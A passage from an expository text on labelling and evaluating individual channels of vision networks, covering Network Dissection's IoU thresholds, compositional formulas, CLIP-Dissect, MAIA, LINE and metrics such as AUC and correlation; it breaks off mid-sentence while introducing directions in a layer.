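The concepts in the table add up to more than 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. A pixel can also have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each channel *k*, the program does the following:

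1. It runs every image *x* through the network and records the channel's map.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the channel's values exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the annotated image by interpolation and marks the pixels that reach the threshold. These form the active region *M<sub>k</sub>*(*x*).
4. It compares the active regions with the outlines *L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) of every concept *c*, using the IoU for the whole dataset:

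$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. It labels the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided this is above 0.04.

A map in VGG16's last block has 196 values, so the threshold leaves about one active position per image on average. A selective channel has many active positions in a few images and none in the rest.

The sums in step 4 include only images with at least one label from the same category as the concept. Otherwise a channel that detects wheels would get a lower score for responding to wheels in collections where nobody had outlined parts.

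Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its intersection over union (IoU) with a concept's labelled regions exceeds 0.04, and they score a layer by the number of different concepts its channels detect. Molnar's *Learned Features* reports that in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, 193 of the 512 channels matched no concept and 91 matched "dog", which counts only once in the layer's score.

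### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues tested their labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, for which they already had human-written descriptions of channels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with a channel's most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a given phrase described most of these regions. The phrases included both the labels and the human-written descriptions, shown in random order without their source. The table covers only channels that people had been able to interpret.

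| Convolutional layer | Channels people could interpret | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the fifth layer, 71 per cent of 194 channels is about 138, or 54 per cent of the whole layer. The same calculation for the first layer gives 21 of 96 channels, or 22 per cent. Early channels respond mostly to simple patterns, for which Broden has few suitable words. One channel in the fourth layer was labelled "crosswalk", but people had written "horizontal lines".

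*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the study, divides the results by type of concept. In the fifth layer, workers accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for objects but only 39 per cent of those for textures. For scenes, they accepted 86 per cent of the automatic labels and 81 per cent of the human ones, though this comparison covers only 21 channels.

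These are good results for a program that needs no viewer, although the workers judged only the strongest responses.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off of 0.04 as "surprisingly low" and unexplained. Suppose that a channel's active region and a concept cover equally large areas. Precision and recall by area are then the same number, *p*, and the relation between IoU, precision and recall gives

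$$p = \frac{2 \times \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}} = \frac{0.08}{1.04} \approx 0.077$$

A channel can count as a wheel detector even when only 7.7 per cent of its active area shows wheels.

Even the best channels are far from a close match. Molnar shows a GoogLeNet channel for dogs with an IoU of 0.203. If the channel's region and the labelled region were equal in area, 34 per cent of each would overlap. According to the same critique, none of the examples in the 2017 paper exceeds 0.30. If precision and recall are both above one half, the IoU must be above one third, so none of these examples meets the standard that Gale and colleagues suggest for a detector, at least when counting pixels at this threshold.

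However, the cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.0025, so the cut-off is 16 times as high. A channel that passes is very likely to have some connection with its concept, but the concept may still be a poor description of the channel.

Bau and colleagues also report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't help to decide whether a particular channel is labelled correctly.

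### Concepts that are too large or too small

The threshold makes some concepts almost impossible to match. A channel is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels, whatever it detects. If a concept fills a share *q* of the pixels, the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the combined area cannot be smaller than the larger one. So

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(0.005,\, q)}{\max(0.005,\, q)}$$

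| Share of pixels the concept fills | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 |

A channel that responds only to sky fails if sky fills more than 12.5 per cent of all pixels, as it would if sky filled half the picture in more than a quarter of the photographs. A channel that detects eyes perfectly fails if eyes fill less than 0.02 per cent of all pixels, an average of 10 pixels per 224 by 224 image, including images without eyes.

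Colours are close to the upper limit. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1 per cent of the pixels and cannot have an IoU above 0.055.

The limits assume that every image is annotated for the concept's category, which is not true of Broden. For textures, the program counts only about 6,600 images, or 11 per cent of the dataset. If all the strong activations of a channel for stripes are in these images, it is active on about 4.5 per cent of their area instead of 0.5 per cent. The limits therefore differ between categories, but very large and very small concepts are still at a disadvantage.

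This also affects which label a channel gets. Suppose 90 per cent of a channel's active area is sky and 10 per cent is aeroplanes, while sky fills 15 per cent of the dataset and aeroplanes fill 0.5 per cent. The IoU is 0.030 for sky and 0.053 for aeroplanes, so the program labels the channel "aeroplane".

### Other reasons for a wrong label

Network Dissection can only assign labels from Broden's list. When the right concept is missing, the channel gets either no label or the name of something related, such as "crosswalk" for horizontal lines. Labels can also be wrong when two concepts often appear together. Aeroplanes stand on runways, so a channel that detects one overlaps to some extent with regions labelled as the other, and a small difference in how people drew the outlines can determine which label the channel gets.

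A concept can also win by luck, because the program takes the best of more than a thousand scores, each with some random error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large these errors can be. For a list of |*C*| concepts, all the measured IoUs are within *r* of their true values with probability 1 − δ, where

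$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of independent examples in which the channel is active or the concept is present. With 1,000 examples and a probability of 95 per cent, *r* is 0.043 for a single concept and 0.073 for 1,197 concepts. Both exceed the cut-off of 0.04.

This is a worst-case limit, and most errors are far smaller. If the true IoU is 0.04, the typical error with 1,000 examples is about 0.006. But neighbouring pixels are not independent, so *n* is closer to the number of images than to the number of pixels, and it may be small for rare concepts.

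Chance doesn't explain most of the labels, because the number of matched concepts fell by 80 per cent when Bau and colleagues replaced the channels of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of them. Yan and colleagues relabelled the channels of a ResNet-50 using each of 100 random samples from a probing dataset. Network Dissection's labels changed less than those of a newer method, possibly because Network Dissection uses the location of a concept as well as its presence. These samples all came from the same collection of images, though, and labels can change much more when the collection changes.

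### Different images, different labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled the channels of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, once with each of two collections from Broden. ADE20k (19,733 images) consists largely of scenes, while Pascal (10,103 images) has many more animals. In the second-to-last layer, 123 channels got a label from both collections.

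| Channel | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | aeroplane (0.19) |
| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues judged the two labels to be very different for about half of the 123 channels that had passed the cut-off twice (60 channels, or 69 according to the fuller list in their appendix).

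Some of the disagreements may have a simple explanation. Channel 384, for example, could be responding to large round parts, which washing machines and bicycles both have. Others are harder to explain. Seven of the channels are all labelled "pool table" when matched using ADE20k, but have seven different labels when matched using Pascal: aeroplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and television.

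The channels could also be polysemantic, responding to several concepts, with a different one showing up in each dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 channels have an IoU above 0.04 for both labels. This argument is not conclusive, because IoU also depends on how common a concept is. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. A channel that responds equally to dogs and to a piece of furniture could easily exceed the threshold for dogs in Pascal but not in ADE20k.

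Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the probing images and checking how often it reproduces the original predictions. It did so for 75.7 per cent of the images with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal, so the ADE20k labels are probably more reliable for this network. Even so, a label should be reported with the name of the dataset used to produce it.

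### Labels made of several concepts

A single word cannot describe a channel that responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore combines Broden's concepts into formulas with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one channel. To score a formula, the program combines the concepts' outlines pixel by pixel, then calculates the IoU as it would for a single concept.

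With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, counting equivalent ones separately. Mu and Andreas used beam search to avoid testing them all. Their program keeps the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach the desired length. It can miss a good formula whose first part scores badly alone. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a search that is certain to find the best formula, and gives an example of a formula that beam search missed.

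For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula for that channel includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds, but excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. A person can see from the formula alone that "sports field" would be a better label.

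Formulas can also indicate that a concept is missing from the dataset. Mu and Andreas found a channel with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects have little in common except vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

They then inspected 128 random channels and their formulas by hand. They judged that 88 (69 per cent) responded to a meaningful combination and that the other 40 were polysemantic. Of the 88, 50 had formulas with clearly related words, 28 responded to a common visual pattern but had formulas with unrelated words, and 10 responded to a narrower version of one of Broden's concepts.

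Higher scores are partly a result of the method. A search that allows longer formulas can still choose the best short one, so the highest possible IoU never falls as the length limit rises, even if the extra concepts fit only a few stray pixels. More candidates also mean more chances of a lucky match, but this effect is moderate. Going from 1,197 concepts to 12 billion formulas raises Yan and colleagues' error limit by nearly 60 per cent. Even a mean IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an overlap of only 18 per cent between regions of equal area.

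### Labels for weaker activations

Network Dissection and the formula search both leave out 99.5 per cent of a channel's values. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used a clustering algorithm to divide each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges of similar values, then searched for a three-concept formula for each range. They also ruled out most formulas without calculating their exact IoU, which cut the time for one search from over an hour to less than two minutes.

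| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Channels with an uninformative label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The uninformative labels are formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit almost every image. La Rosa and colleagues recognised them because the same kind of label appeared in every range in untrained networks. The lowest range has both the highest IoU and the least useful labels because large regions overlap by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40 per cent of the pixels have an expected IoU of 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.04 would be meaningless in this range.

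Labels often become more specific as activation rises through the higher ranges. One channel responds first to streets in general, then to streets in increasingly specific settings. CLIP's Trump channel behaves similarly. Another channel's labels change completely between ranges, from windmills to closets to amusement parks.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas had found for the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues call their judgements subjective. Their criterion is also stricter, because an unrelated concept could appear in any of five formulas rather than just one. Still, the large difference suggests that a label based on the top 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations often does not apply to the rest.

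### Outlines drawn by a model

All of these methods need images that people have outlined by hand, and few such datasets exist. The 2020 study of the aeroplane channel in VGG16 had already used a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically, but it could outline only the kinds of object it had been trained on. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead uses an open-vocabulary model, which can look for anything a user names. The user writes a list of concepts, the model assigns each pixel to the most likely one, and the search for formulas continues as before.

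La Rosa and Gilpin first tested this on a scene network with ADE20k, where they could compare the segmentation model's outlines with human ones. The two sets of outlines gave similar mean IoU scores. For the highest activations, the mean was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones, and for the lowest it was 0.212 and 0.219. But the two sets led to the same labels only 56 per cent of the time for the highest activations. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same kind of object. Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

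The method is most useful where no suitable outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin applied it to a network that identifies species of birds. When they used ADE20k's images and human outlines instead, the best-matching labels included "pool table" and "car", which are irrelevant to the network's task. With photographs of birds and a list of species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU for the highest activations rose from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 participants, the average rating for relevance to the task rose from 1.5 to 4.3 out of 5.

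Users can also add a concept they think is missing. One channel in the scene network seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20k has no such label, so the channel's formula consisted of terms for brand names. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose. An unsuitable suggestion usually does little harm, because the search discards concepts that fit worse than those it already has. But somebody still has to look at the channel's images to notice that a concept is missing.

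## Naming channels with vision-language models, and testing the names

Network Dissection and its successors can use a concept only if a person or a segmentation model has outlined it in the images. Vision-language models remove this requirement. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers of the same length, and its training makes the lists similar when the text describes the image. A program can therefore estimate how well any word fits any photograph without needing an outline.

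### Matching activations to words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP to choose a channel's label from a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The photographs need no annotations. The program has three steps:

1. CLIP compares every photograph with every word. The program converts the results for each photograph *x<sub>i</sub>* into probabilities *p*(*t* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) that add up to 1 over all words *t*.
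2. The network processes the photographs, and the program records the average of the channel's map for each one.
3. The program scores every word by how well it fits the photographs with the highest averages, and the best-scoring word becomes the label.

The score is

$$S(t) = \sum_i \log\big(1 - w_i + w_i\, p(t \mid x_i)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* represents how likely photograph *i* is to be a true example of what the channel detects. It falls from 0.998 for the top photograph to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. Keeping the weights below 1 prevents one odd photograph from ruling out a good word, because with a weight of 1 the loss for a poor fit would have no limit. With these weights, a word that does not fit the top photograph at all loses about 6.2 points, and one that does not fit the hundredth loses 3.5. The last term lowers the scores of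 words that would suit almost any channel, using *p*(*t*), the word's average fit to the top images of all channels in the layer.

The method labelled the channels of five ResNet-50 layers in less than four minutes. Network Dissection needed more than four hours.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the names of ImageNet's classes. With those 1,000 names as the list and ImageNet photographs as the probing dataset, 95 per cent of the labels were exactly right. The figure fell to 70.5 per cent with Broden's photographs and to 46.2 per cent with CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs. Changing the scoring formula had an even larger effect. A simpler score, the cosine similarity between a unit's activations and a word's fit over all the ImageNet photographs, gave the right label only 15.9 per cent of the time, probably because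 it gives too much weight to photographs that barely activate the unit.

CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet the method correctly named 46 of 118 units for dog breeds and 22 of 59 for bird species. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A label can therefore be right even when none of the images it is based on shows the concept, and a person looking at those images cannot confirm it.

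Hidden channels have no official names to check the labels against. Oikarinen and Weng found that the labels matched well for 65.5 per cent of 500 randomly chosen units. They note that averaging a channel's map discards the location of the response, which makes simple patterns harder to identify, and that the method sometimes names an object where a texture or shape would do. They add that it cannot name what CLIP does not recognise, and that a single word is often not enough to describe a channel.

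### Captions and experiments

Captioning methods generate phrases instead of choosing them from a list. MILAN, from 2022, is a small captioning model trained on people's descriptions of channels' top-activating images. Oikarinen and Weng found that its labels were often too general, such as "vehicles" for a channel that responds to buses. Other researchers have complained that its labels are too specific.

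Describe-and-Dissect uses ready-made models instead of training its own. It cuts out the parts of images that strongly activate a channel, and an image-to-text model captions them. A language model condenses the captions into a few candidate labels, and an image generator draws pictures of each candidate. The method then chooses a label based on how the channel responds to the pictures.

MAIA gives a language model tools to investigate a channel. The model can look at the images that activate the channel most, generate new images or edit existing ones, and then choose its next experiment. In principle, it could test a channel that seems to detect wheels on images of a clock and a dinner plate, and revise its description if the channel responds to those too. Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 ResNet-50 channels for their crowdsourcing study. This cost about $65, including second attempts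 for around ten channels that got no description the first time. At that price, describing all 26,560 channels of the network would cost about $17,000.

In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used the multimodal model GPT-4o to name channels of a VGG16. For each of eight photographs, they found the five channels most relevant to the network's answer. They gave GPT-4o other images that represented each channel, with the important areas highlighted, and had it describe what these areas had in common. Twenty-one volunteers agreed 78 per cent of the time that the description fitted the representative images, but only 61 per cent of the time that it fitted the highlighted area in the original photograph.

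One of these channels received the label "circular holes or openings with a distinct rim", based on cassette reels and birdhouse entrances. In a photograph of a lizard, the highlighted area was the eye. Someone who had seen only photographs of animals might well have called this an eye channel. The drop from 78 to 61 per cent probably understates how often the labels fail on new images, because the volunteers judged only photographs in which the channel mattered to the network's answer.

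### Proposing a concept and measuring the response

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, let a language model revise its guesses in the light of the channel's response. Their program begins with ImageNet's 1,000 class names and 50 photographs of each. It keeps the five classes that activate the channel most on average, adds five at random, and scores all ten again on generated pictures. Then it repeats the following steps ten times:

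1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL makes five pictures of the concept, from various angles and in various kinds of light.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the channel's average activation becomes the concept's score.

Finally, the language model tries to sum up the three best concepts in a single concept, and the program scores it the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

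The table shows some of the scores for channel 1255 in the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes.

| Stage | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| Start | chocolate sauce | 0.06 |
| Round 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| Round 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| Round 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| Round 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
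| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The low scores are as useful as the high ones because they rule out other explanations. The channel might have responded to pool tables and gym equipment because both have flat surfaces, or to dumbbells and barbells because they are made of iron, but it hardly responded to tests of either idea. Top-activating images could not have ruled these explanations out so directly.

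Still, "weightlifting" may not be the right label. A generated picture of weightlifting is likely to show a gym as well as weights, and detecting gyms would be useful in a network that classifies scenes. The language model's proposals never included an empty gym. Three of its ten rounds repeated concepts that were already in the list, and the program left the high score for pool tables unexplained. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow the best-scoring idea and neglect others, which is a particular problem for polysemantic channels.

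Across the networks they tested, about a quarter of the final labels were new concepts from the language model, and the rest were ImageNet class names. They also checked some labels on real photographs by having an image-editing model remove the concept. Removing a steam train reduced the activation of the "steam train" channel to almost nothing. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or altered something else, so a person has to inspect each result.

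### A carton channel with the label "cat"

Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the images that most strongly activate a carton-detecting channel may contain cats. A program that names the channel from those images alone could easily label it "cat". In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by adding similar images that do not activate the channel.

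An older method, FALCON, had already used such images. It collected labels separately for images with high and low activations and deleted every label that appeared in both groups. This filter is crude because it discards labels that are partly right. Only about 20 per cent of channels met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, and its developers turned to groups of channels instead.

Bouanani and colleagues subtract gradually. They take the 30 images that activate a channel most. For each, they find the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those that activate the channel less than average. The partner of a cat in a carton will often be a cat somewhere else. The program then calculates

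$$v = \phi^{+} - \gamma\, \langle \phi^{+}, \phi^{-} \rangle\, \phi^{-}$$

where φ⁺ is CLIP's list of numbers for the activating image and φ⁻ the list for its partner, both scaled to length 1. The angle brackets stand for the similarity of the two lists, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract.

CLIP's lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the first measures "carton" and the second "cat", and a photograph of a cat in a carton has the list (0.6, 0.8). "Cat" is the better label, by 0.8 to 0.6. The partner, a cat on a sofa, has the list (0, 1), so the similarity is 0.8. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), and "carton" becomes the better label. With γ = 0.5, the result is (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" is still better, but by a smaller margin. The program adds up the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the label whose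 CLIP list is closest to the total.

The partner images can also help produce better candidates. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model both sets of images and asked what was present in the first but absent from the second. The table gives their results for 200 channels of a ResNet-50. Each figure is the channel's average activation on generated pictures of its label, as a percentage of its highest activation in the dataset. SemanticLens, which the new method extends, uses only activating images. Linear Explanations fits concepts to the whole range of a channel's activations.

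| Method | ImageNet names only | Plus suggestions from activating images | Plus suggestions from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 32.4 | 34.1 |

Subtraction raised the score by 6.2 points over SemanticLens, and better candidates added another 6.8. Most of the 6.8 points came from suggestions based on activating images alone. The 200 channels were the ones with the highest average activation, so they may not be typical of the layer.

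Subtraction can remove too much. In one case the activating images showed elephants and the partners showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared removed "animal", and the closest remaining label was "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5 the label was "African elephant". The method works badly when the two sets of images are nearly identical, as they were for photographs of skin lesions.

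The carton example has a deeper problem, which Bouanani and colleagues mention as a limitation. A channel might respond only to a cat in a carton. Cats elsewhere would then activate it weakly, and the subtraction would still produce the label "carton". Distinguishing this channel from one that detects cartons requires photographs of cartons without cats. For another unit, the top images mostly showed spiders in webs, but the image with the fifth-highest activation happened to show a web without a spider. That image supports the label "spider web" more directly than the subtraction does.

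### What a test of a label must catch

A label is a prediction that the channel will respond to images that show the concept and not to others. In their 2025 framework, Oikarinen and colleagues use this idea to put nearly all published tests into one form. Each test compares the channel's activations across a set of images with a record of which images show the concept. Some tests make the comparison pixel by pixel instead. The record can come from existing annotations, people, a model or the instructions given to an image generator. The test images should not include those used to produce the label, since a label can fit accidental features of those images.

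In the paper's simplest example, a channel responds to pets. The dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The channel is active for the first three.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IoU is the only measure that gives the right label a higher score than every other label. In their paper, Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names of the first two columns, because they treat the channel's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it.

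Many other errors are labels that are too broad or too narrow. For example, "digital clock" is too narrow for a channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and "bird" is too broad for one that responds only to birds in flight. The missing-labels test imitates narrow labels by deleting correct labels, and the extra-labels test imitates broad ones by adding wrong labels. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, on real networks and on simulated units. The table shows the results for real networks.

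| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Difference between mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
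| AUC | 52.8% | 100% | no |

None of the nine measures left out of the table passes. Cosine similarity is very sensitive to a channel's average activation, a weakness that the tests do not reveal. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the averages first.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the channel more strongly than a random image without it. The paper calls this version "inverse AUC". Suppose a channel is active only for wheels, and one image in 1,000 shows a wheel. The channel's AUC is 1. If half of the wheel labels are deleted, those images are counted as having no wheel, but they make up only about one in 2,000 of the images in that group. The AUC therefore falls only to 0.99975, while the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71.

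### Asking people about more than the top images

People judge whether an image contains a concept more reliably than models do, but they usually see only the images that activate a channel most. The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues instead aims to estimate the correlation between a channel's activation and the concept's presence across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

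A small random sample does not work for this purpose. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, 90 random images will contain no example 91 per cent of the time. This is why the study concentrates on informative images, a technique called importance sampling. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates how likely each image is to show the concept. The chance of selecting an image *x* is then roughly proportional to

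$$q(x) \propto \big|\,\bar a(x)\, \bar c(x)\,\big|$$

where *ā* is the activation and *c̄* is SigLIP's estimate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. An image that the method chooses ten times as often as a random draw would counts only a tenth as much in the result. This gave the same accuracy as random sampling with about one thirtieth of the ratings.

Raters also make mistakes. If 1 per cent of images show a concept and each person is wrong 13 per cent of the time, an image for which two people answer "yes" has only a 31 per cent chance of showing it. If SigLIP's estimate beforehand was 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the chance rises to 98 per cent. Using SigLIP's estimates reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

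The study paid 72 cents per label to have two people rate each of 90 images. This is much less than $4, which is the cost of rating every image divided by 150. At 72 cents per label, testing one label for every channel of a ResNet-50 would cost about $19,000. The savings come with an expected error of 12 to 16 per cent in the correlation.

The table gives the average correlations for channels in the last block of a ResNet-50. INVERT chooses the class name with the highest AUC.

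| Method | People's ratings | People's ratings with SigLIP's estimates | SigLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Linear Explanations has an advantage in the last two columns because it used SigLIP to find its labels, but it also comes first in the human ratings. The differences between the next two methods are within the margin of error. MAIA comes last, even though it can run experiments. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods with large language models produce labels that are too specific because they concentrate on the highest activations, and that the quality of these labels varies more from channel to channel.

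All of these correlations are low. Even the best method's labels account for only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in activation (the square of the correlation). This is partly because people answer only "yes" or "no", whereas a channel can respond weakly to one wheel and strongly to another. But a label that described most of what a channel does should still have a correlation much higher than 0.2.

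### An AUC of 0.97 and a correlation of 0.08

Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated LINE mainly with CoSy, a benchmark that generates images of a label and compares the channel's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. They also used SigLIP to calculate correlations on real photographs. These are the averages for 100 channels of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. (The paper prints the correlations multiplied by ten.)

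| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 |

LINE is best on both measures, but its AUC looks almost perfect while its correlation looks close to zero. The AUC means that a generated picture of the label activates the channel more than an ordinary photograph does in 97 of 100 comparisons. The correlation instead measures how well the label predicts the channel's activation over a collection of real photographs, most of which do not show the concept. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.081 means that the label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in activation.

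A label can have a high AUC and still be much too narrow. Suppose a channel is equally active for the 1,000 of 50,000 photographs that show wheels, and inactive for the rest. The label "bicycle" fits 100 of the 1,000. All the bicycle photographs activate the channel and few of the others do, so the AUC is 0.99. But the correlation between the label and the channel's activity is only 0.31, even if every photograph is correctly marked as showing a bicycle or not. The right label, "wheel", would score 1 on both measures.

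Generated images make it difficult to use a stricter measure. A benchmark like CoSy records which concept each image was generated to show, but not which of the ordinary photographs also show that concept, so some labels are missing. A measure sensitive to missing labels would lower the scores of correct names, which is why such benchmarks use AUC and the difference between mean activations. Oikarinen and colleagues found that these two measures cannot reliably detect a label that is too narrow. They propose using generated images only for recall, measuring precision on real images, and combining the two in an F1 score.

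LINE also has an advantage on this benchmark because it picks the label whose generated pictures activate the channel most, and CoSy gives higher scores to labels whose generated pictures activate the channel strongly. Both use the same image generator, but that explains little of the result, since LINE's AUC fell only to 0.95 when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a different one. The similarity between how LINE picks labels and how CoSy scores them is harder to rule out as an explanation.

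A simpler version of LINE skips the ten rounds of revision and uses the best class name from the initial list. Its AUC on the same ResNet-50 was 0.92 and its correlation 0.077, almost the same as for the full method. Averaged over all six networks, revision raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, and for three of the networks the correlation was higher without revision. This comparison, made by Zaigrajew and colleagues, suggests that revision mostly finds concepts that activate the channel more strongly, without describing its other responses any better. They nevertheless take LINE's high rank by correlation as a sign that its labels describe the full range of activations.

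The low correlation does not prove the labels are bad, because SigLIP's scores are only estimates. If these scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true presence of wheels, and their errors are unrelated to the channel, a perfect wheel detector labeled "wheel" would have a correlation of 0.3 with the scores instead of 1. A less accurate label would have a proportionally lower correlation.

The correlations also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. For CLIP-Dissect's labels in the same layer of a ResNet-50, Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.033, Oikarinen and colleagues 0.190 and Bouanani and colleagues 0.208, all using SigLIP and ImageNet photographs. The choice of channels accounts for some of this, since Bouanani and colleagues used the most active ones, but it doesn't explain the sixfold difference between the first two figures, and none of the papers explains it either.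 The ranking of the methods also changes, with Describe-and-Dissect doing better than CLIP-Dissect in the LINE study but worse in the SigLIP scores of the crowdsourcing study.

LINE's 0.081 is therefore comparable only with the other correlations in its own table, where it is the highest. The gap between it and the 0.24 for Linear Explanations doesn't show that LINE's labels are three times worse. Human ratings would allow a better comparison, and at 72 cents per label, testing LINE's labels for all 100 channels would cost $72.

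## Whether a single channel is the right thing to name

Every labelling method so far names one channel at a time. The low correlations suggest that these names predict activations badly. The methods may be at fault, but a single channel may also be the wrong thing to name. A network could store "wheel" as a pattern across twenty channels, none of which responds only to wheels.

### Directions in a layer

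At each position of its maps, a layer with 256 channels produces 256 numbers. A direction is a set of 256 weights, and its activation at that position is the weighted sum of the channels:

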